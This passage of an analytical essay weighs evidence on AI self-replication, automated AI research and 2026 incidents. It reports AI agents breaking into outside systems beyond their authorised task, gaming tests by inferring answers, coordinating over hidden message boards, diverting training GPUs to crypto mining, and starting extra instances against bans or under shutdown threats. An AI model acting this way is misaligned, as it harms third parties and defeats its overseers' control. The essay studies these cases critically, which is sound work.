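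Pan and colleagues describe a case in which a Qwen model copied itself without an explicit order. According to a file on its machine, the system would soon shut down permanently to make way for a new version. The researchers asked the model to study the file and try to "maintain the system's persistent operation" during the upgrade, and it installed a copy elsewhere. Pan and colleagues call this spontaneous, but the request included keeping the system running, so the model may simply have interpreted its instructions too broadly. They give no success rate for this case, so it shows only that the behaviour can happen.

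Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) presents a larger set of tests in which the instructions never mentioned replication. The researchers ran each model as an online service on a cluster of linked computers, where it could start more instances of itself. They told it to reduce its workload to a healthy level whenever it became too high. Starting more instances is a standard way to do this, and three were enough.

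Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 started extra instances in every trial, but never more than they needed. Qwen-2.5-72B started too many in all ten of its trials. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the laboratory's tests, concludes that more than half of the agents had a pronounced tendency towards "uncontrolled" self-replication. That conclusion depends on how often a model must start too many instances to count. In the laboratory's published results for this task, 14 of the 21 models or model versions exceeded the required number at least once, but only 7 did so in at least half of their trials.

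"Self-replication" also means something milder here than in the Palisade experiment. The agents used permissions they had been given on a cluster they were supposed to manage. The closed models didn't copy their weights, since each new instance was a program that contacted the same model on its developer's servers. Starting eight instances when three would do wastes resources and could disrupt other services, but it is much less serious than escaping.

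Shanghai AI Lab then changed the instructions for four of the models and ran ten trials of each version. In one version, it told the models not to use or interfere with any of the cluster's resources. In another, it added that the operators would shut them down and replace them if they failed at their task. The table shows how often each model still started an extra instance.

| Model | Original task | Told not to use resources | Also threatened with shutdown |
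|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 90% | 20% | 30% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B, without step-by-step reasoning | 100% | 90% | 90% |

The researchers read the result for o4-mini as a sign that pressure to survive makes an agent more willing to break a rule. But the rise from 20% to 30% is one extra trial out of ten, and none of the other three models became more likely to start an instance under the threat. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-32B mostly ignored the ban on using resources, which is more striking but also hard to interpret, because the instructions contradicted each other. The model had to fix an overloaded service without using the resources that would fix it.

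### Replication under threat of termination

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an update from the same laboratory, built the threat into the environment through an automatic process that kept removing instances of the agent's service. Adding more instances to the same group didn't help for long, because the process removed those too. To keep the service running, the agent had to set up a separate group that the process wouldn't affect.

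Of the 21 models or versions, 18 started an extra instance in at least one trial, but only 7 ever set up a separate group, which was the lasting solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet set one up in 70% of its trials, DeepSeek-V3 in 50% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 40%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the most excess instances but set up a separate group in only 20% of trials. Many of the others, such as Qwen-2.5-72B, kept adding instances to the shrinking group.

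Liu and colleagues describe this as escaping an existential threat, but the agent may only have been following instructions. It had been told that its main job was to keep its service "continuously available" and that it had to act if the number of instances fell. An agent that was good at following instructions would do the same even if it had no interest in its own survival. Researchers could test this by having the agent look after an unrelated service, such as a weather website, under the same conditions. If it rescued the website just as often, the original results would be evidence of obedience and competence rather than self-preservation.

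The update's summary of changes also states that the threat raised a "recovery" rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 0% to 70%. These figures appear to be the rates at which the model started more instances than necessary in the load-balancing and termination tests. The two tests set different tasks, so the rise can't be attributed to the threat alone. The models in the termination test date from 2024 to mid-2025 and are well behind the best current ones, which might be better at finding the lasting solution, more careful about limits, or both.

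### Copies that stay the same

No copy in these experiments improved itself or used its new chips to train a better model, design a more efficient one or practise breaking into machines. Either the test ended once the copy worked, or the copy went on to the next target with the same weights and instructions. Each machine in the international chain had one AI chip, which is far too little computing power to train a successor.

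The seizure loop requires that captured computing power make an AI better at capturing more. Researchers could test this safely on an isolated network by letting some copies use the target's chips to improve their weights or tools, having others move on unchanged, and comparing how well both groups do against the next target. The existing chain results can't replace this comparison, because each target had a different flaw. Qwen3.5-122B's success rate fell from 19% to 9% to 6% along the chain, but the later targets may have been harder.

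## Tests and company figures on AI doing AI research

Researchers have separately tested whether AI can do AI research, using hardware that developers own or rent. The leading AI companies also publish figures on how much of their research AI does and whether its help has sped up progress. Both the tests and the figures concern the software loop.

### Two unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central question of a paper that was finished but not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answer. That paper's authors, who had spent months on the same problem, then reviewed what the agents wrote.

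The researchers did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. One was about whether changes to a language model's weights could measure and control its personality traits. The other was about a detector that would warn users when a model for analysing tables of data had become less accurate on new data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, chips for experiments and full internet access.

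The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty chip set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven project collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

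The research itself was poor. On the conference's scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the original authors gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1. The agents' first ideas resembled the authors' own, but the agents dropped them after quick tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data. The agent working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. An AI reviewer built into the set-up rejected every draft, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

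Two cases are too few to show how often agents would fail. Agents that could answer half of all such questions well would still fail both a quarter of the time. But these two failures are still informative, because the scores were far below what a paper needs for acceptance and the logs show the same mistakes in both runs. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. That agent found a more realistic dataset, but it made no original contribution either and used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

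The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches to the questions. Some of the researchers who designed the study are known for arguing that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to happen soon, and they disclose this. These biases could explain a borderline rejection but probably not scores of 1 and 2. A bigger limitation is that models change quickly. Anthropic had restricted its stronger Fable 5 model's abilities in this kind of work, so the researchers couldn't test it properly, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a few weeks after the paper came out.

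### Tasks with a clear score

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports much more impressive results. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

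Anthropic points out that the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Engineers have presumably already removed most of the waste from the code for their biggest models, so the result doesn't mean that Claude can make the training of a leading model 52 times as fast. The test is more useful for comparing models with one another and with a person doing the same task.

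In a longer project, also from April 2026, Anthropic had a group of agents work on an open problem in AI safety, which is how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Results were scored by how much they closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. In August, Anthropic reported that its automated alignment researchers had mitigated all ten of their target failures.

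These successes are compatible with the two rejected papers. When a task has a clear score, an agent that tries a bad idea loses only some computing time. Without a score, the agent has to decide what evidence would answer the question, whether a disappointing result is final, and when to abandon an approach. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment made those decisions badly.

If an automatic judge could score research reliably, developers could use its scores to train models on open-ended research. The AI reviewer in that experiment noticed many of the same faults as the human reviewers. But both papers were bad, so the experiment didn't test whether it would have recognised a good one.

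Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement directly. It collected 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model in November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

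The rise from 51% to 64% is some evidence that judgement is improving. But Anthropic chose the moments with hindsight, and an agent working alone wouldn't know which of its decisions to reconsider.

These weaknesses matter less if AI research is mostly incremental, as Anthropic argues. In its account, developers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart. If so, agents could speed up most of the work without ever having good taste in research questions. Kirgis and colleagues accept that this is possible and say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended.

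Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the past efficiency gains they could explain to the transformer and one other change. This gives some reason to doubt Anthropic's argument, because a few rare ideas may matter more than a lot of incremental work.

### What companies report about their own research

The companies' figures are internal, and outsiders can check few of them. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Human review of the code has also become a new bottleneck.

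Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a broader measure that Anthropic published in September 2026. It rates each kind of research work from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI works without human involvement. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of Anthropic's AI research at this level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. At level 3, AI may do large parts of a task under close direction, and more than 90% of the research was at this level or above. None reached level 5.

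Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from internal records, such as messages between staff. A model may misjudge how much of a project another model led, especially if the staff involved wrote little about their own part. The rise is probably too large to come entirely from such errors, but the exact figure of 26% is less certain than the direction of change.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people directing the work. Help Net Security reported at the time that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully had needed human intervention.

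Newer figures are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which the company published on 18 November. It estimates how often agents complete a task on their own, for tasks of different lengths:

| Time a person would need | Success rate, March 2026 | Success rate, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but on 35% of those that involved starting one and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). If researchers learn what agents do well and give them more of it, the success rate rises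 even if the agents don't improve. The rate could also understate improvement, if researchers give agents harder work because they trust them more.

OpenAI also asked its researchers where their ideas came from. For GPT-6 Astra, researchers on the first and largest stage of training credited people with every central idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the same day as the November report, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was human but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

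These are the recollections of a few employees of a company that benefits if its product looks inventive. They are still among the most relevant evidence in the report, because they concern the part of research that the agents in the NeurIPS experiment did badly.

### Why automating 80% of the work gives at most a fivefold speed-up

Suppose a research project has ten steps, done one after another, and each takes a person one day. If AI does eight of them instantly, the project takes two days instead of ten, which is five times as fast. Improving the AI at those eight steps can't raise that figure, because people still need two days for the other two. If the AI instead needs a tenth of a day for each step, the project takes 2.8 days and the speed-up is about 3.6 times. This is another case of Amdahl's law, which Lambert used to argue that adding agents brings diminishing returns.

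The 80% in this example is a share of working time, not of code. Suppose researchers spend 40% of their time writing code, and AI writes 80% of that code instantly. They save 32% of their time, so they work about 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic's figure of more than 80% of merged code is therefore compatible with quite a small speed-up.

The same calculation applies to the share of research that Claude leads. If that 26% of the research had previously taken 26% of the staff's time and now took none, research overall would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, because supervising Claude takes time.

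Employees' own estimates are much higher. In March 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. By October, users of the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

METR spent eleven weeks examining this question at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos avanzan al doble de velocidad que antes* (2026) reports that METR considered the October answers very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little thought in informal polls and because faster individuals don't speed up the whole company to the same degree. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already noted that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

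OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. A team that would accept losing 40 of its 100 people must think the remaining 60 could do about as much with the agents as 100 could without them. That would make each person about 1.7 times as productive, far less than 12 times.

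The two companies' answers aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's researchers may have imagined using older agents rather than none, and they may have been reluctant to give up colleagues. But the difference shows how much such estimates depend on the question asked. Computing power may also already be harder to do without than staff, since the researchers would give up a smaller share of it.

### Whether AI progress has sped up

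Employees could work much faster without producing better models any sooner. A more direct test is whether the models are improving faster. Under its safety policy, Anthropic checks whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. In September 2026, the company found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI.

In the same month, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that progress looked fairly ordinary. He thought an OpenAI chart showed flat results on real research tasks. That reading is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's November figures, in which success on tasks of two to four hours doubled in seven months, unless the two sets of tasks were very different.

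The Epoch Capabilities Index gives Naam better support. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, compares Epoch's estimate of the trend with OpenAI's. Epoch found that the best models had gained 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025. OpenAI's rate is only about 17% higher, and differences between the two versions could account for some of the gap.

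The strongest evidence of a larger speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). METR interviewed staff and had access to internal data and test results for unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

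METR was confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster and so could not explain the change. It guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from the use of AI. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level, which is below the doubling in Anthropic's test, and other causes would have added about 0.2. METR's result therefore differs less from Anthropic's September finding than the headlines about doubled speed suggest, although the 1.9 and the 80% are both uncertain enough that the true figure for AI alone could be above or below 2.

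The 1.9 estimate is uncertain. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in harder-to-measure work. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make a normal pace look like acceleration. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR did the analysis, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

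*Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post, raises similar doubts about an earlier jump, Mythos Preview's high score on the index. It suggests that the model may have been larger than its predecessors, in which case later models might return to a slower pace. It also considers whether Anthropic optimises more heavily for its own tests, which would inflate its scores compared with Epoch's. Naam had tried to put the Mythos score on the public scale and found a less impressive result, but the post suggests that his analysis contained errors.

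Outsiders can't settle these questions, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removal on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a real danger if the details are useful, but removing them means the public has to rely on METR's judgement. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including how well the company meets its safety policy.

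Even a confirmed doubling would not show that an intelligence explosion had begun. Suppose models had been gaining 14 points a year and AI assistance raised this to 28. If the assistance then stayed equally useful, progress would continue at 28 points a year without accelerating further. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the loop was still too weak to sustain an acceleration, and METR's doubling doesn't by itself contradict that estimate.

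### Why the speed-up could grow suddenly

People who expect a fast takeoff can reasonably reply that these modest figures describe the past. Better research takes months to produce a better model, and the public sees the model's scores only after its release. For example, the technical report for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model had estimated the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR got a higher figure because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. If the pace is rising, estimates from public models will usually be too low.

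The other part of the reply comes from the ten-step example. Automating the first 80% of research time raises the maximum speed-up from 1 to 5 times, and automating the next 19% raises it to 100 times. If AI took over research at a steady rate, progress could speed up modestly for years and then enormously as the last human steps were automated. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop at Georgetown University, called automated AI research a possible source of "major strategic surprise". Others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

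This reply shows that steady figures today are weak evidence against a later acceleration, but not that the last steps will be automated soon. The remaining human work is probably what AI does worst, such as deciding which questions to ask and when to give up on an approach, and it could stay at 10% or 20% of the total for a long time. One OpenAI researcher who thought people still had better ideas than the agents told the company that he or she had no confidence that this would last, but nobody can reliably predict from such doubts when it might end.

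Other limits would remain if people were removed from the process. In Anthropic's description of full recursive self-improvement, the pace depends on how much computing power is available and how quickly AI finds more efficient methods. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in this because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

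## What AI agents did in real incidents

In the Palisade experiments, researchers told each agent which machine to attack. In 2026, AI agents also broke into the systems of real companies and at least one government, in several cases without being told to. These incidents show how agents behave outside replication tests.

The table compares the popular story with five incidents in which nobody had asked for the agent's behaviour. It shows whether each agent entered systems without permission, copied itself, gained computing power, or used anything it gained to improve itself.

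| Case | Entered without permission | Copied itself | Gained computing power | Used gains to improve itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | Yes | None reported | A little, mainly for reaching other systems | None reported |
| Anthropic models and three organisations | Yes | None reported | Code ran on 15 systems | None reported |
| UK AI Security Institute tests | Unclear: 19 unsanctioned internet actions in 122 runs | None reported | None reported | None reported |
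| OpenAI agent and Australia's Medicare | Yes | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| ROME, an Alibaba-linked agent | No break-in reported | None reported | Yes, chips meant for its own training | No, it took chips away from training |

Behaviour marked "none reported" may still have happened. Most accounts are short, and most of the information comes from the organisations that were running the agents.

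### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing spent several days breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs the website where some agents in the Palisade experiments downloaded model weights. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit flaws in software. Each agent had to attack a practice target and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do at their best. It relied on isolated environments to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another.

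The agents were supposed to be isolated, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them made contact through an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

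OpenAI's technical report lists the systems and data the agents accessed between 10 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 "workers", the parts of Hugging Face's live system that process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. Within 13 hours of first running code on a worker, they had administrator-level access to several clusters of machines. They also took over a computing environment rented by a customer of Modal, a cloud company.

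Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. The next day, OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

The agents' goal was to pass the test. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to complete in the intended way, and agents given those tasks started looking for ways to cheat. Within hours, they had worked out what the flags must be without carrying out the attacks. But in the reasoning that the models write before acting, the agents assumed that a grader would read the record of each run and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI was not using such a grader, so the agents could have passed by handing in the flags.

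METR concluded that the main motive for attacking Hugging Face seemed to be to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal answers. It used AI to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The labels overlap, and METR did not check them in detail:

- 97 showed interest in the scoring system.
- 89 were looking for solutions or records of other attempts.
- 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or login details.

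The last figure is the most relevant to the popular story. METR found that agents often had no clear account of how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful. This resembles Omohundro's resource argument, except that the goal is a high test score rather than winning at chess.

Other behaviour fits Omohundro's argument less well. He expected his robot to protect itself, but some of the OpenAI agents volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own runs, because the results would help other agents. In one message, an agent told another to go ahead only if it would accept "permadeath". Many volunteers had little time left or had concluded they could no longer pass, so they had little to lose. OpenAI's training in collaboration may also have contributed.

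The agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this did little to stop them. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." At least one refused to take part, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but continued its intrusion. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in.

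### What the agents did with the access they gained

The agents gained control of other people's machines but got little computing power from them. They used the machines to run scripts, reach the internet and enter other systems, while the models kept running on OpenAI's hardware. On 12 July, a large share of the runs ended at almost the same moment, for reasons METR could not determine, and the attack died down. If the leading agents had installed working copies of themselves elsewhere, those copies could have continued the attack. OpenAI's account of the intrusion does not describe the agents copying model weights or using the captured machines for training.

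The agents' access compounded in a way that resembles the seizure loop, since each system they entered gave them login details or connections that helped with the next. Their ability did not compound. They wrote better shared tools as they went along, but their weights stayed the same.

OpenAI's timeline suggests a less deliberate way that unauthorised access could change a model. Agents began improvising message boards during training in May, and some had reached the internet by the end of that month. OpenAI reports that the agents that set up the July message board came from a model trained during this period. If using the boards helped agents succeed at their training tasks, training would have strengthened the habit.

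That would be a small feedback loop, in which breaking rules leads to a model that is better at breaking them. OpenAI's training process would make the improvement on OpenAI's own chips, and the model would not get any better at AI research. It is unknown whether this happened, because METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

### Other break-ins during tests

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. By mid-October, Anthropic had disclosed at least four cases of its models hacking outside systems, according to The Straits Times.

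The software package that reached 15 systems was not a copy of the model that wrote it, although a computer worm might begin by spreading this way. The faulty set-up also makes the motive harder to judge, because an agent that can reach a real company's server during a test may treat it as part of the exercise. The Hugging Face attack is better evidence that agents will knowingly exceed their instructions, because the reasoning of many agents involved shows that they recognised the limit.

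The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet in 122 runs of its own cyber tests, or about one for every six runs, which is too many to be a fluke. But the category is broad. An agent that looks up a hint on a website it was told to avoid would count, even though it hasn't broken into anything. METR cites the institute's incident report as evidence that other companies' agents have improvised message boards, as OpenAI's research model did.

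In another case, an OpenAI agent broke into a system belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, during an internal test. A HuffPost Greece article based on Reuters reporting (*Reuters*, 2026) says the agent breached the Medicare database and reached both public and non-public records. The Straits Times calls the target a government website and reports that OpenAI apologised. In *Rogue AI Agents Hacked a Government Website (2026)*, Aleinikov counts three hacked sites in all and reports that both OpenAI and Australia's prime minister confirmed the incident. These accounts agree that the agent got in without permission, but they leave it unclear how much it accessed.

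Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that OpenAI's agents hacked or tried to break into government and university websites in at least four incidents besides the Medicare case. One of the attempts began with simple requests to retrieve data. An agent can therefore turn to hacking even when its task has nothing to do with security, which makes it harder to blame this behaviour on the hacking tests alone.

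### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

The closest of these cases to an AI seizing computing power involved ROME, an experimental agent trained by a research team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that ROME tried to mine cryptocurrency during training, although nobody had told it to. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) reports that ROME diverted GPUs from its own training to mining and opened a hidden connection to an outside server.

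The news reports all rely on the team's own paper, so they don't confirm one another. They also differ on what happened, with Axios describing an attempt to mine cryptocurrency and The Block reporting that ROME did divert the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* adds that Alibaba Cloud's firewall had flagged activity typical of mining. The researchers first took the activity for an ordinary security breach, then traced it to the agent.

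If The Block's account is right, an AI agent has taken computing power for a purpose its developer hadn't approved. But the chips already belonged to the people training it, and mining left fewer of them for making ROME more capable, which is the reverse of the seizure loop.

Tom's Hardware reports that the suspected cause is reinforcement learning, because it encourages an agent to try different actions. An agent could start mining this way without planning to use the money. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) instead connects the case to instrumental convergence, since money and computing power help with almost any goal.

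Exploration seems the simpler explanation, because mining took chips away from ROME's other work. The team could test this by checking what the agent wrote before it began mining and whether it later tried to spend the coins. Using mined coins to rent a server would be much stronger evidence for the resource argument.

### Attacks that people ordered

In several attacks reported since October 2026, agents were working for human criminals. These attacks are useful evidence of how much an agent can do once it has a goal, but they tell us little about what an AI would do unprompted.

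HuffPost Greece describes a Chinese-speaking hacker whose agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded at over 100 companies. The campaign used about $5,000 worth of computing, or around $50 per successful break-in. At the rental price of $2 an hour used earlier, $50 rents an H100 for 25 hours, so an AI that could capture one for $50 would break even after about a day. But the hacker's agents mostly attacked online shops, which rarely own such chips, and capturing well-guarded AI hardware would probably cost far more.

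Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* describes an agent that attacked a telecommunications company and 13 organisations that used its infrastructure. Its operator sent messages as short as "Go on" and "Stop". When security software blocked the agent's tools, it changed its approach without being told how. The attack lasted more than two weeks, which shows that an agent can keep up an intrusion with little supervision. However, many of the details come from the agent's reports, and it is unclear whether security researchers confirmed them with the victims.

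The Ukrainian report *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (Інше ТВ, November 2026) covers an attack on French media, entertainment and education websites. Google said that Russian-speaking hackers had set up agents to find and exploit software flaws with no human involvement. It called this possibly the first fully automated cyberattack, although people still chose to build the system and start it.

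One attack was aimed at AI computing. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) describes an agent that spent two weeks trying to get into Perplexity, an AI search company. It was looking for Amazon cloud login details that would let someone run two of the newest AI models at another customer's expense. It failed at Perplexity, but related attacks reportedly obtained cloud login details at two other companies.

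This resembles the first step of a seizure loop. If the operator used the stolen accounts to run more agents, and those agents stole more accounts, the operation could grow without anyone moving a large file of weights. But the owner would see a growing bill and could cancel the login details. Stolen accounts also let a thief use a model without having its weights, so they help much more with running extra agents than with building a better one.

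### What company disclosures may leave out

The companies involved are the main source for most of these incidents, and sometimes the only one. In October, India's cybersecurity agency announced that AI models under test had entered Indian organisations' live systems and read confidential records. The Straits Times reports that none of the victims had noticed. The AI companies had voluntarily told the agency about the break-ins. If a company misses such an incident or keeps quiet about it, the public may never find out.

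Companies can also miss what their own agents are doing. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping from their test environments. OpenAI's own report says an alert on 27 June led staff to the agents' improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

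OpenAI allowed an unusual amount of outside scrutiny afterwards. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at its offices and received about 1,300 records of agents' runs. But OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says that nothing important to its conclusions is missing apart from the redactions it marks.

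The investigators also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to read the records. Some records were millions of words or word fragments long. METR found no sign that the model had lied in its analysis but could not rule it out. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, so METR's account may make the agents' motives look better than they were.

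The Decoder describes questions that METR thinks a full investigation should answer, including whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. The July investigation covered neither question, but both matter for predicting what a more capable model would do.

OpenAI's public account also changed as it learned more. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the company later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services and said that its next model, Astra, was not involved. According to the technical report, a different model in Astra's family had regained administrator access to an OpenAI system on 19 July. Both statements can be true, but the one about Astra is more reassuring on its own.

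These gaps could hide either more serious incidents or a large number of trivial ones. They especially weaken the evidence on self-replication, because a developer's test records show what an agent does inside the test, but a copy running on a stranger's server would leave most of its records there. But copying a leading model's weights would mean moving a very large file out of the developer's systems, which would give the developer another chance to notice.

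### Why believers and doubters cite the same cases

People who believe the popular story can point out that a harmless goal was enough to start a serious attack. The OpenAI agents were trying to get a passing score, and in doing so they collected login details, took over machines and ignored limits they had recognised. Large numbers of them worked together, and OpenAI took more than a week to connect them to the attack. Before 2026, much of this had only been predicted, from examples such as Omohundro's chess robot.

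Doubters can point to the agents' limited aims. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, that it knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The July attack came later, but METR's account of it describes agents pursuing a test score rather than lasting control.

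The resource argument doesn't depend on malice, so the agents' lack of it is a weak objection. A better objection is that their goal was short-term. An agent whose only goal is to finish its task has little reason to keep stolen machines afterwards, let alone spend months using them to build a successor. But longer tasks could make lasting access useful, and companies are training agents to work for longer without supervision.

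The test conditions also support both sides. OpenAI had removed safeguards, many of the tasks were impossible, and the main model was an unusually persistent research prototype. OpenAI says the safeguards in its public products would have detected the behaviour. If so, ordinary use is less dangerous than the attack suggests. But a developer's most capable models often run first in internal tests and research, where such safeguards may be switched off.

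In the same *Progress Report*, METR judged that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small operation without human knowledge or permission, but could not keep it going against a determined effort to shut it down. The July attack fits that judgement. The agents operated for days while nobody was looking for them, and lost most of their access soon after people began looking.

More chips would have done little to help the agents learn how their test was scored, so the attack is weak evidence of what they would do if they lacked computing power. An agent told to train the best possible model on a small budget would have a much more direct reason to seize computing power. None of the five cases in the table involved that situation.
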